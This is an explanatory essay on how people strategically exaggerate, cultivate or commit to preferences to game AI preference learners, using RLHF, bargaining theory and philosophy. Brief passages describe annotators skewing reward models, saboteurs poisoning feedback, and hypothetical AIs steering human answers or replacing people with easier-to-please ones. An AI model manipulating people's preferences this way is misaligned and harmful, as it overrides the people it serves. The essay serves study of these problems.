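# Strategic manipulation of preferences by the people an AI learns from

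## How an AI learns what people want, and how people can game it

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their ratings, comparisons, choices or statements. Music and video services use it to choose what to play next, and AI companies use it to train chatbots to give answers people like. An AI that acts widely in the world also needs goals that people can live with, but nobody knows how to write such goals down in full. Some researchers hope that preference learning can help with this problem. It is the main method of value learning, the proposal to have an AI learn human values from people.

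A system of this kind, called a learner from here on, acts on what it infers, and the people around it can realise this. Someone who shares a learner with others may gain by seeming to want more than they do, by coming to want more, or by making it impossible for themselves to settle for less. The subject here is this strategic behaviour and what a learner ought to do about it.

### Three ways to infer a preference

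Developers usually train language models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A person, the annotator, sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second system that gives every response a numerical score. They then train the chatbot towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The method relies on comparisons because people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can define one.

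To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry formula. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, the formula gives the chance that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to about 73%, a lead of 2.2 points to 90%, and a lead of 4.6 points to 99%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. If annotators chose A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, A ends up about one point ahead.

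A single comparison doesn't show how strongly an annotator feels, because someone who barely prefers A gives the same answer as someone who would be miserable with B. The formula estimates strength from consistency, which is easy to fake. Suppose an annotator's honest judgement would favour A 73 times in 100. If they mark A 99 times instead, A's lead grows from one point to 4.6, and no single answer looks odd. Training can then enlarge the effect. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised case, training multiplies the original chance of each response by e raised to the power of β times its score, then rescales the results to add up to one. The constant β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. If two responses start out equally likely and one leads by a single point, the leader appears 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

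One annotator among thousands can shift a common score only slightly. Each member of a household or small office can have more influence on an assistant that adapts to the group, because each supplies a large part of the evidence it learns from.

Other learners watch what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning applies the economists' idea of revealed preference, that a person who chooses one thing over another shows a preference for it. The learner observes someone's behaviour and estimates the reward function, a scoring of outcomes, that would explain it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that the method assumes the person is rational, or at least "noisily rational", meaning they usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. Some assumption about rationality is unavoidable. Franklin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof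 by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone cannot establish both what someone wants and how rational they are. A man who takes the stairs every morning may like stairs, or he may dislike them and choose badly, and the learner cannot tell which from his behaviour without a further assumption.

In an assistance game, a person and an AI share the aim of satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are. The AI starts with a range of guesses and treats whatever the person does as evidence, such as answering a question, correcting the AI, or reaching for the flour. Because the AI is uncertain, it has a reason to ask before it acts and to accept correction. The person also has good reason to be truthful when the AI serves nobody else. That reason weakens when the AI serves two people who want the same scarce thing.

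These methods usually assume that people's wants exist independently of the learner and that the evidence reflects them, with some noise. RLHF often relies on a stronger assumption. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of a single truth. They think this is a mistake wherever people really do disagree, and they support their view with a theorem showing that, given unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that here rates an option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. An annotator's judgment is then in effect a vote, and annotators who know this may vote tactically.

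Franklin and colleagues question whether the wants themselves are independent. They argue that preferences depend on surroundings, skills and past behaviour, and that people often do a thing first and come to like it later. If so, the shared assumption can fail in two ways. The evidence may reflect a person's calculation about what the learner will do with it, or the want may be real but exist only because the learner is there to respond to it. The second kind of want is an endogenous preference, one that the situation or institution in which a person expresses it has helped to produce.

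### Ana, Ben and twelve hours

Suppose Ana and Ben share an AI assistant that has twelve hours to work for them this week. Both have research and drafting to hand over, their needs are about equal, and neither has a better claim. The assistant infers how much each wants from their messages, ratings and habits, then proposes a division. Neither gets any hours unless both accept. If both are honest, six hours each is the obvious split, but Ana would like more.

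She can exaggerate, which means reporting or acting out a preference that is stronger than, or different from, the one she has. She might tell the assistant that a report due on Friday needs nine hours of its time when five would do. Since the assistant also learns from behaviour, she can exaggerate without saying anything false. She can send requests at midnight marked urgent, or give poor ratings to good work whenever the assistant spent little time on it. This changes the evidence the assistant learns from, but she still wants what she wanted before and can still accept six hours.

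In cultivation, Ana changes what she really wants because the new want brings her an advantage. She has noticed that the assistant gives more time to people who care more, so she takes up family history. She reads about it every evening, joins a society and writes to distant cousins. After some months she cares a great deal about parish records that the assistant could be searching, and when she asks for nine hours she is telling the truth. People often take up interests for mixed reasons, and a neighbour who fell into the same hobby by accident might want the same thing just as strongly, differing from Ana only in how the want came about.

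Ana's remaining option is to commit herself by giving up her freedom to accept less, so that the others must adjust. She sets her account to reject any division that gives her fewer than eight hours, hands the password to a friend who is away until next week, and makes sure Ben and the assistant know. She has reported her preferences accurately, and they haven't changed. Seven hours would still suit her much better than none. But she can no longer accept seven, so the others must choose between giving her eight and having no assistant.

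If the assistant could read both minds without error, exaggeration would stop working, because the assistant would see that the report needs five hours. Cultivation would still work, because Ana does care about the parish records as much as she says. The assistant might also find in her memories the reason she took up the hobby, but it would still need some view about whether the origin of a want matters. Commitment may even work better than before. The usual weakness of claiming that one cannot yield is that the claim might be a bluff, and the assistant could check that Ana's is not.

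More accurate inference, the goal of most technical work on preference learning, is therefore a remedy only for exaggeration. With the other two moves, the learner can know exactly what Ana wants now and still not know what to do.

The example makes the boundary between cultivation and commitment look sharper than it is. Ana could brood on fairness until she would sincerely rather have nothing than settle for seven hours. This cultivated want would have the same effect as a commitment, without the password or the friend.

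### Neighbouring problems

People give learners misleading evidence for many reasons other than seeking an advantage. Franklin and colleagues note that the wording of a question can sway the answer, and that people reason with limited time and knowledge. Ben may ask for seven hours because he is bad at estimating. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as evidence accumulates. More data will not remove systematic biases, but Ben has no stake in his error and would be glad to have it corrected. Ana's false evidence favours her, so if the assistant corrects for it, she has a reason to try something else.

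A saboteur has a different aim, and marks bad answers as good to spoil the system or to plant a fault that can be used later. Ana wants the assistant to work well, because she gains only if it acts faithfully on what it has inferred about her. A search for damaged or malicious data would probably miss hers, which looks like the record of a busy person.

Researchers have also written a good deal about the reverse case, where the AI changes what people want or say they want. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an agent that learns its values by asking questions could steer the answers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, phrasing things ambiguously, or asking leading questions. In 2007, someone on a discussion forum asked whether it might be easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe to fit them. *The Preference Utilitarian's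 Time Inconsistency Problem* (Wei Dai, 2010), a post on another forum, LessWrong, imagines an extreme case in which a superintelligent AI is instructed to maximise the satisfaction of whoever exists. The AI might persuade everyone to be content with things as they are, or kill them all and create new people who are easier to please.

Safeguards against that danger do little to prevent what Ana did. Even if the assistant never tried to influence anybody, she would still have a reason to take up family history, since she only needs to guess correctly how it divides its time. Ethical tests written to protect people from manipulation also fail to rule out what she did. Franklin and colleagues report one such test, from the philosopher Colburn, which condemns covert influence because its victims cannot understand why they have their preferences. The test accepts changes that people bring about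 in themselves, such as by learning or deliberately shaping their own character. Ana passes because she shaped her own character and knows why, so if she did anything wrong, she did it to Ben.

### How the problem came up in 2010

In January 2010, the same month as Dai's post, contributors to the forum reached the human side of the problem while discussing how an AI could represent a group. The standard utilitarian method is to average the members' utility functions, the numerical scales on which each person ranks outcomes, but there is still no agreed way to compare one person's scale with another's. To avoid the comparison, one participant proposed building a separate AI for each member, with that member's utility function, and letting the AIs bargain. If they failed to agree, a lottery would give one of them control of everything. The participant thought this was fair because it gave everyone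 equal bargaining power.

A reply pointed out that members could exaggerate their preferences. For example, a member who ideally wants 6 units of some good could program their AI to want 12, then have it retreat to 6 in exchange for concessions on something else. The reply suggested that preventing this would require a sincere utility function taken directly from the person's brain.

The discussion produced two answers. The first was that people would not need to deceive their own AIs if the AIs could not read each other's minds, because a loyal AI that knew the truth could bluff the others more skilfully than its owner could by misleading it. Exaggeration would continue, but the AI would do it instead of the owner. The second answer, which matters more for what follows, was that even reading sincere preferences directly from the brain would leave the scheme open to exploitation, because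 people can strategically rewrite their own preferences. The resulting person may be less happy, but the person who chose the change gets what they wanted and need not care much about their successor.

Another comment acknowledged the problem, but said that bargaining theorists already knew it well and that AIs would have to deal with it anyway if they were to negotiate with one another. The discussion did produce a partial defence against one tactic, in which an AI threatens to bring about something terrible unless the others give way. The proposed remedy was to set a floor under every AI's scale at the value of the lottery, so that nothing could count as worse than a failure to agree. The floor would not stop Ana, because she threatens nobody by taking up a new hobby, and with her locked account she threatens nothing worse than a failure to agree.

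The remark about the unhappy successor also raises a problem that is easy to miss when we talk about Ana's "preferences". Ana would have been content with six hours, but she chose to become someone who lies awake over parish records. An assistant meant to give Ana what she wants has to decide whether to serve the earlier Ana or the later one, and Ben's share of the twelve hours depends on that decision.

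There are six serious views of what the AI should do. The simplest is that preferences should count equally whatever their history, so that Ana's passion for parish records weighs as much as her neighbour's. Economists who design voting rules and auctions would look for a strategyproof rule, under which no one can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. A more practical proposal is for learners to rely less on what people say and more on choices that require them to give something up. Some philosophers would have the assistant give Ana and Ben a fair share each and leave them to form wants that fit within it. Others would discount any preference that a person adopted for leverage, meaning the extra share of an outcome they gain because others, or the learner, respond to that preference. The last view is that an AI should serve the person's reflective self, which in Ana's case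 means what she would want if she had full information, time to think and nobody to outmanoeuvre.

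## Why exaggeration and commitment pay in bargaining

How much Ana gains from any of her three moves depends on the rule the assistant uses to turn preferences into hours. The best-known rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes it alongside its main alternatives. The rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. For Ana and Ben, that is zero hours each.

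### Claiming never to have enough

Suppose Ana's utility from x hours is √x. Four hours give her 2 units and nine hours give her 3, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. Ben's utility is the number of hours he gets. In bargaining theory, these utilities also describe how people feel about risk, since a person values a gamble at its average utility. A coin toss for all twelve hours gives Ana an average utility of √12 / 2, or about 1.73, which is the same as getting three hours for certain. Ben would need six certain hours to match the coin toss. Economists call a utility function like Ana's concave, because its graph gets less steep as the hours increase.

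If both are honest, the assistant looks for the x that maximises

√x × (12 − x)

At six hours each, the product is about 14.7. Moving one hour from Ana to Ben lowers her utility by about 9% and raises his by about 17%, so the product goes up. Setting the derivative to zero gives 12 − x = 2x, so Ana gets x = 4 hours and Ben gets eight, and the product is 16. She gets less because the first few hours satisfy her so well.

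If Ana tells the assistant that every hour is worth the same to her, it maximises x × (12 − x) instead and gives her six hours. Her true utility rises from 2 to about 2.45. Ben loses two hours although he told the truth.

Kıbrıs works through the same game using a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. The results below are converted into hours for Ana and Ben.

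| | Ben reports steady value | Ben reports falling value |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana reports steady value** | Ana 6, Ben 6 | Ana 8, Ben 4 |
| **Ana reports falling value** | Ana 4, Ben 8 | Ana 6, Ben 6 |

Ana does better by claiming steady value whatever Ben reports, and the same holds for Ben. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Crawford and Varian (1979) showed more generally, in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, that each party's dominant strategy under the Nash solution is to claim the least concave utility function the rules allow. With a single good, that function is a straight line.

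No concave report can win Ana more hours than a straight line, because the Nash solution moves hours towards whoever's utility would rise by the larger proportion. If she has x hours and her reported utility is concave and starts at zero, another hour adds no more than her earlier hours did on average, so it raises her utility by at most a fraction 1/x. A straight line reaches that limit at every point.

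If both parties play this way, they divide the good equally. The result assumes two people, one divisible good, common knowledge that both prefer more of it to less, and a rule that reports must be concave. Kıbrıs credits Yakar Kannai with a 1977 version for several goods, in which everyone already knows how each person ranks the possible bundles, so people can lie only about the strength of their preferences.

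Six hours each is a decent outcome, and Ana and Ben might have chosen it without an assistant. But the assistant learns nothing useful about how much they value its time, since the split would be the same whatever their true utility curves were. The result also protects only people who understand the game. If Ana and Ben both have square-root utility and only Ana knows what to claim, she gets eight hours and he gets four.

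Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, accepts the ban on other kinds of report when an arbitrator can dictate the form of the reports, but sees no reason why people willing to lie about their utility would otherwise respect it. Without the ban, Ana could claim that hours become more valuable to her the more she has. In Gómez's version of the game, claims that are too greedy to fit together lead to a coin toss for everything, much like the lottery in the 2010 forum proposal. No report is then best against every report the other person could make. With Ana's and Ben's true preferences, any division that gives her between three and six hours can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing their report alone. Ana is indifferent between getting three hours and tossing the coin, and Ben is indifferent when she gets six. Whoever can fix a claim first and stick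 to it chooses the division within that range.

### Claiming to want everything more

An assistant might instead maximise the sum of reported utilities, as a utilitarian would. Let both Ana and Ben have square-root utility, so that honest reports give them six hours each. If Ana doubles every number on her scale, the assistant maximises

2√x + √(12 − x)

The sum is largest when a little more time would add the same amount to either term, so 1/√x = 1/(2√(12 − x)). Squaring and rearranging gives x = 4(12 − x), so x = 9.6. Ana now has 9.6 hours and Ben has 2.4.

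If Ana tripled her scale, she would get 10.8 hours. If Ben copies her multiple, they each get six hours again, and both have a reason to go higher. This can continue indefinitely unless the assistant sets a maximum. The sum is even more sensitive to exaggeration when both have linear utility, because stretching her scale by 1% then gets Ana all twelve hours. An annotator who gives unnaturally consistent ratings stretches a scale in much the same way.

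Stretching one person's utility scale doesn't change the Nash solution. Doubling Ana's scale doubles the product at every possible division, so the same division still has the largest product. Someone who prefers to add utilities can get similar protection by first putting everyone on a common scale. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive a rule of this kind from a set of axioms. The rule is to rescale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1, then add the results.

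Ana can still lie about how much she values each hour relative to the others. Suppose Ben truthfully reports that all twelve hours are worth the same to him, about 0.083 each. Ana reports that each of her first eleven hours is worth 0.09 and the twelfth is worth 0.01. Her reported value is higher than Ben's for eleven hours, so the assistant gives her eleven and Ben one.

Ben can defend himself only by lying too. He could claim 0.165 for each of his first six hours and almost nothing for the rest. To take one of those six, Ana would have to claim more than 0.165 for a seventh hour. Because a concave scale cannot value a later hour above an earlier one, she would have to claim at least as much for each of her first six, and her total would exceed 1. Ben is therefore safe at about six hours, but neither report now closely reflects what the person wants.

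A party can sometimes get more by understating how much they value something. The egalitarian rule gives both parties the same gain in utility. If Ana and Ben both have linear utility and Ana claims to get only half a unit from each hour, the rule gives her eight hours and Ben four, since each then has a reported gain of four units. A safeguard designed to catch exaggerated wants would miss this. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most they could hope for, can also be manipulated. If Ben's utility is linear and Ana honestly reports hers as √x, this rule gives her about 4.6 hours, but she can get six by claiming that each hour is worth the same to her.

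### When there are several things to divide

So far Ana and Ben have been dividing one thing, and the assistant has known that both want more of it. Suppose the assistant now has twelve hours of research help and twelve hours of drafting help to offer. Ana cares more about research and Ben cares more about drafting, so each could lie about which kind of help they prefer as well as how strongly they feel.

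Bargaining can be compared to an imaginary market in which Ana and Ben have the same budget and prices adjust until nothing is left over. With suitable preferences, Ana might buy eight hours of research and four of drafting, while Ben buys the reverse. Economists call this an equal-income competitive allocation. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that every such allocation, calculated from people's true preferences, is an equilibrium of the misreporting game. The theorem covers two people who may report any concave, increasing utility function, and a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The market in the theorem is "constrained", meaning that nobody can plan to buy more of a good than exists.

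In the example, both people lie by claiming that an hour of research and an hour of drafting are worth the same to them. Sobel and Gómez both use the fact that these rules give each party at least half of the highest utility they reported. Ben's claim therefore secures him twelve of the twenty-four hours. Ana can get at most the other twelve, and she would most like those to be eight hours of research and four of drafting. By the same reasoning, Ben can't improve on his share by changing his report. Their reports leave many divisions tied, and the game's tie-breaking procedure can select this division.

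The outcome therefore still reflects what Ana and Ben really like, even though their reports do not. Dishonest reports can thus lead to a sensible division, but they don't guarantee one. The game has no dominant strategies, and it has other equilibria. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, warns that manipulation can produce outcomes that everyone would agree to change. Such outcomes can be avoided if people report linear utilities, as Ana and Ben do here. With two people, any equilibrium in such reports leads to a competitive allocation. For larger groups, Kıbrıs needs the further assumption that everyone prefers having some of every good to going without any one of them.

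Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* later extended the result to the rule that puts everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them. The extended result covers any number of people and goods, again with concave, increasing reports. Equal-income competitive allocations are equilibria under this rule too, and Sobel gives conditions under which they are the only equilibria where people don't randomise their reports.

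An equilibrium assumes that everyone responds well to everyone else's lies. This may be true of trade negotiators with staff and months to prepare, but it is less likely in a household where one person has worked out how the assistant divides its time and the others simply tell it what they want.

### The advantage of being unable to yield

Unlike a false report, Ana's locked account works even when everyone knows the truth. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why "weakness is often strength" in bargaining. In many negotiations, there is a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal. At every point in that range, at least one side would concede more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows this. If one side can make itself unable to concede, the other must accept its terms or get nothing.

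Schelling came across the idea in graduate school, and recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* getting it from reviews of a book on game theory, not from the book. Years of negotiating over foreign aid and military matters then supplied examples. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces the 1956 essay mainly to the aid negotiations, and follows Schelling's later use of the idea in nuclear strategy and self-control.

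The essay's main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 but who wants to pay $16,000. If he says he won't go higher, he is unconvincing, because he would. But suppose he makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, more than it is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, the buyer can truthfully and convincingly say that he won't pay more than $16,000.

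Schelling also explains how the other side can undo such a commitment. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. Most contracts of this kind only move the negotiation to someone else. They work if that person is hard to reach, which is why it matters that the friend holding Ana's password is away until next week. Ben also needs to know about the lock before he makes his own decision, because a commitment he hasn't heard of cannot influence him and may ruin the deal by accident.

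It may do so because Ben can lock his account too. Schelling imagines a culture where everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If people bargain face to face, the first to say it wins. If they bargain by letter, each may write it before the other's letter arrives, and then no sale is possible. If Ana and Ben have both committed to getting eight hours each, they need sixteen and the assistant has twelve. Neither gets anything, so each loses the six hours an equal split would have given them.

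The risk is worth taking only if Ben is unlikely to commit too. Suppose they must decide simultaneously. If neither commits, they get six hours each. If only one does, that person gets eight and the other gets four. If both do, they get nothing. Someone who cares only about the average number of hours, and who thinks the other will commit with probability p, expects 8(1 − p) hours from committing and 4p + 6(1 − p) from holding back, so committing is better when p is below one third. If each commits a third of the time, they get nothing in one case out of nine and average about 5.3 hours each, less than if neither could commit. The Ana whose utility is √x should be more careful, because losing everything hurts her more. For her, committing is better only when p is below about 16%.

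These odds change if the two sides don't have an equal opportunity to commit. If only some people belong to the "cross my heart" culture, they have an advantage over everyone else. A person who is known to be unreachable also has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't deter them. If Ana is the only member of the household who knows how to change the account settings, Ben has little choice but to accept four hours.

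Later models make toughness a matter of degree. In one that Nash described in 1953, as Kıbrıs recounts, both parties name the utility they demand and receive it if the demands are compatible. If the demands clash, negotiations break down with some probability; otherwise both still get what they demanded. As the probability of breakdown approaches one, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. The danger of a clash can therefore lead people to a moderate division without an arbitrator.

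The economist Rasmusen describes another model, in which being tougher wins a larger share but makes breakdown more likely. The party with the larger share has more to lose from breakdown. If the split is eight hours to four, Ana would risk eight hours by pushing for a ninth, while Ben would risk only four by pushing back. Both models weaken the case for extreme demands, but they apply less to Ana's lock, which prevents her from adjusting after she learns what Ben will do.

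### Wanting more as a form of commitment

Schelling's other examples include union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation. If the officials expect an offer of $1.60 an hour and want $2, they persuade the members that the employer can easily afford $2, and that a negotiator who brings back much less must be incompetent. The officials can then truthfully say they could not accept $1.60. Although no contract binds them, they have changed what the members want, and the members would now strike.

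A person can do the same to themselves, but they may lose something by it. Schelling considers a house-buyer who likes the house because it is near his business. If he moved the business, the house really would be worth only $16,000 to him, but he would be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. If this were always true, nobody would gain by deliberately developing a want.

Ana's case is more promising. Under the Nash solution, if she really came to value each hour as much as the last, she would get six hours instead of four without lying. Even on her old scale that is better, at about 2.45 instead of 2. Under the sum rule, she would get her 9.6 hours by really coming to care twice as much.

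In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved that such opportunities are the normal case. They distinguish a player's actual payoff, which measures success, from the payoff the player tries to maximise. Any difference between the two is a distortion, which may be a mistaken belief, such as overconfidence, or a real preference, such as spite. In almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of it increases the player's actual payoff. "Almost every" is meant in a technical sense, in which the exceptions depend on coincidences in the payoffs that small changes would remove.

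*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), their companion paper, explains why. A distortion changes both how its holder behaves and how others behave towards them. A player who was already making the best choice loses almost nothing directly from a small distortion, just as a short step from the top of a hill loses almost no height. But the other players were not choosing what was best for this player, so even a slight change in their behaviour can make a noticeable difference. A small enough distortion in the right direction therefore gains the player more than it loses.

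For example, two sellers of the same product have no costs, and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they bring to market. If one seller brings q and the other brings r, the first earns q × (12 − q − r), which is highest when q = (12 − r)/2. When both sellers choose this way, each brings 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose the first seller comes to enjoy selling for its own sake, and acts as though each unit sold were worth 0.3 more than its price. The first seller brings 4.2 units. The second, knowing about this enthusiasm and expecting a more crowded market, cuts back from 4 units to 3.9. If the second had stayed at 4, the first seller's profit would have fallen from 16 to 15.96. Because the second cut back, the first seller's profit rises from 16 to 16.38.

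A stronger taste for selling earns the first seller even more, up to a point. Against a rival with no such taste, the most profitable level is 3 per unit. The first seller then brings 6 units, the second cuts back to 3, and the price falls to 3. The first earns 18, which is 2 more than if neither had the taste, and the second earns 9, which is 7 less.

The rival can acquire the same taste. In equilibrium, each acts as though a unit were worth 2.4 more than its price. Both bring 4.8 units, the price falls to 2.4, and each earns 11.52, less than the 16 they earned when they cared only about money. But a seller who went back to caring only about money while the other didn't would earn just 10.24. Heifetz and colleagues prove that, in a slightly more general version of this market, a population would drift towards the corresponding level of bias from any starting mixture of preferences, provided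 more successful types become more common. This can happen without any planning by the sellers, because successful people may pass on their preferences to their children, or others may imitate them.

Whether the sellers are better off depends on which of their preferences we use. Each gets 11.52 from sales. If we also count their enjoyment of selling 4.8 units at the value they now place on it, each gets another 11.52, for a total of 23.04. They are then better off than they were at 16, although they are worse off by their original preferences. An assistant that judged outcomes only by people's current preferences would count the change as progress.

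The profitable distortion is not always aggressive. Heifetz and colleagues also study people who care about each other's payoffs, and find that moderate spite spreads through the population when one person's efforts reduce the other's returns, as in the market example, while moderate altruism spreads when people's efforts help one another. In one case within the range they analyse, each person ends up weighting the other's payoff a quarter as much as their own. A colleague who really enjoys helping may therefore get more help in return, and their fondness for the work would still be a preference that benefits them.

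### What happens when nobody can see the preference

The advantage comes from other people's responses, so it shrinks when they can't tell what someone wants. Heifetz and colleagues consider a population in which people can see each other's preferences in only some of their encounters. In the two-seller market, the equilibrium bias is 2.4 if the sellers can always see each other's preferences, about 1.3 if they can half the time, and about 0.26 if they can one time in ten. If they never can, the bias disappears, because the odd behaviour would cost a seller money and bring no benefit. The bias also shrinks when people spend more of their time on tasks where nobody else's choices affect the result.

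Other people don't always need to see a preference directly. Heifetz and colleagues note that if the interaction lasts several rounds and each side responds to the other's last move, behaviour can settle at the same equilibrium. Ben may never find out that Ana loves parish records, but he will notice if she turns down every division that gives her fewer than eight hours.

People could also pretend to have a preference they lack. If pretending has no downside, others have no reason to believe them, and the advantage vanishes. If pretending is possible but has a downside, the same model predicts that people will acquire a real bias and then exaggerate it. It may therefore be hard in practice to separate cultivating a preference from exaggerating it, because someone who has learned to want more also has a reason to overstate how much more.

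A preference-learning assistant changes these conditions. Ana's housemates might never have noticed her new interest, or might have ignored it. The better the assistant is at inferring what she wants, the closer she comes to the case where others always see her preferences. The incentive to cultivate a want is strongest in that case.

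## The view that preferences should count as they stand

On this view, an assistant should find out what each person wants now, and how strongly, without asking why they want it. If it can see how much Ana cares about parish records, it could simply accept that she does.

The view doesn't protect exaggeration, since someone who needs five hours and reports nine doesn't have the preference she reports. It also doesn't help against Ana's locked account, because she and Ben would both rather split the hours eight and four than lose the assistant. The view differs from its rivals on cultivation.

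### Why the origin of a want might not matter

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create many of the wants they satisfy, and that these wants therefore can't be urgent. Friedrich Hayek, replying in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from those around them, with food, shelter and sex as the probable exceptions, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He argued that if a want lost its value by having a cause, literature would be worthless, since nobody felt a need for novels before there were novels, and schools try to give children a taste for poetry that many would never have found alone.

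Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusion would have some force if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because rival producers and the example of neighbours also influence consumers. Ana comes closer to this kind of control than any advertiser, because she chose a want and worked every evening until she had acquired it. Hayek's argument shows that a want can matter even though something caused it, but it is a weaker defence of wants that someone deliberately created.

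Another argument concerns who would decide which preferences count less. In a passage reprinted by Econlib (2019), the economist Abba Lerner recalled a teacher saying "You do not want that" about something Lerner did want. A plain refusal would have hurt less, as would being told that the want was wicked. Lerner felt the same anger when people dismissed others' preferences as not genuine because advertising had influenced them. Other motives also shape preferences, as when people take up golf to meet clients or learn French to impress someone. An assistant that gave less weight to preferences with suspect origins would need a ranking of all these motives, and whoever wrote it would have power over what everyone else received.

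Lerner's complaint, though, only rules out telling Ana that she doesn't really want nine hours. The assistant can believe her and still give her six hours.

The argument for giving Ana more hours is that an unmet want hurts even if she developed it for bad reasons. If she gets six hours, she lies awake over the records whether she took up family history to win time or because her grandmother had died. Similarly, a doctor doesn't withhold morphine from a man who broke his leg showing off. Preference utilitarians, who judge acts by how far they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected, find this argument natural. The economist John Harsanyi, who gave the doctrine its best-known modern form, held that people's own preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for them. He made exceptions for preferences that rest on factual errors or careless reasoning, and for hostile ones such as sadism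 and envy. Neither exception applies to Ana, who wants the hours for the records and has no wish to deprive Ben.

### Deferring to choice without "true preferences"

Economists call a related principle consumer sovereignty, which holds that the economy should produce what consumers want. *Consumer Sovereignty*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes this from freedom of choice. A government could set production by its own goals and still let people shop freely for the results. It could also find out what people want, perhaps by psychological testing, and direct resources accordingly. A preference learner is much like a government that takes the second approach. Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* describes the usual attitude that one may criticise people for satisfying their desires inefficiently, but that the desires themselves are simply data.

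Behavioural economics made this view harder to maintain by showing that people's choices often conflict. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Douglas Bernheim argues for deferring to people more selectively. In one example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it holds bananas, which she prefers to apples. She also prefers apples to pears, so she would have taken the red box if she had looked inside again. Bernheim would ignore her choice of box but respect her ranking of fruit. An analyst may think pears make for a better life, but has no objective ground for overruling her.

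On this account, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstands the options in a way that their own information contradicts, and would choose differently without the misunderstanding. Bernheim's clearest case is the American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps in front of a bus. Ana's request for nine hours is not a mistake in this sense, because she knows what the hours will bring her. She had a bad motive for acquiring the taste, but that doesn't mean she misunderstands it. At most, her earlier decision to take up family history was a mistake, if she wrongly believed that the assistant rewards keen people.

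Bernheim also doubts that people have "true preferences". He thinks they weigh the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time. If he is right, the assistant can't set aside Ana's new passion and find her true preferences underneath.

But this part of the theory gives less support to her present wants than it seems to. Under Bernheim's rule, when choices that deserve respect conflict, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone values an object at anything from $3 to $5, depending on the setting, the analyst can say only that they gain between $3 and $5 from owning it. Suppose Ana would have sold an hour of research for $3 before her hobby and would now refuse anything under $5. Treating two periods of her life like two settings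 extends Bernheim's example, but nothing in the case for deference favours the later period. If Ben offers $4 for the hour, the rule doesn't determine whether Ana would be better off selling. We can conclude that she should keep it only if we also assume that the latest preference takes priority.

### What Russell proposes

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the preference-based approach, which it describes as dominant in both the theory and practice of alignment. The approach's best-known advocate is the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

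Russell means preferences about how a whole life or future should go, including details as small as pizza. Nathan Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes Russell's answer to critics who ask whose values he would put into the machine. Russell says he wouldn't put in any, which extends to engineers the objection Lerner made to the teacher. The machine would instead learn a separate model for each person to predict which life that person would prefer, and would treat its predictions as uncertain.

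*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) leaves open the problem of changing preferences. Some change is essential, because infants have none of the wants that adults cultivate. Yet Russell finds it hard to explain how anyone could rationally change their own preferences, since their future self would then be less likely to pursue what they want now. One possible explanation is that the change could also give their future self more time, some of which may serve their old purposes.

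Russell also asks whether the machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035, or some average over time. Ana's incentive would remain under averaging. Wants that last would get more weight, so she would do best to pick a hobby she could never give up.

Franklin and colleagues point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences form, and a learner can count these without looking into the past. If Ana is ashamed of how she came to love parish records, the assistant can weigh her present shame against the hobby, but if she is pleased with herself, it has no such feeling to weigh.

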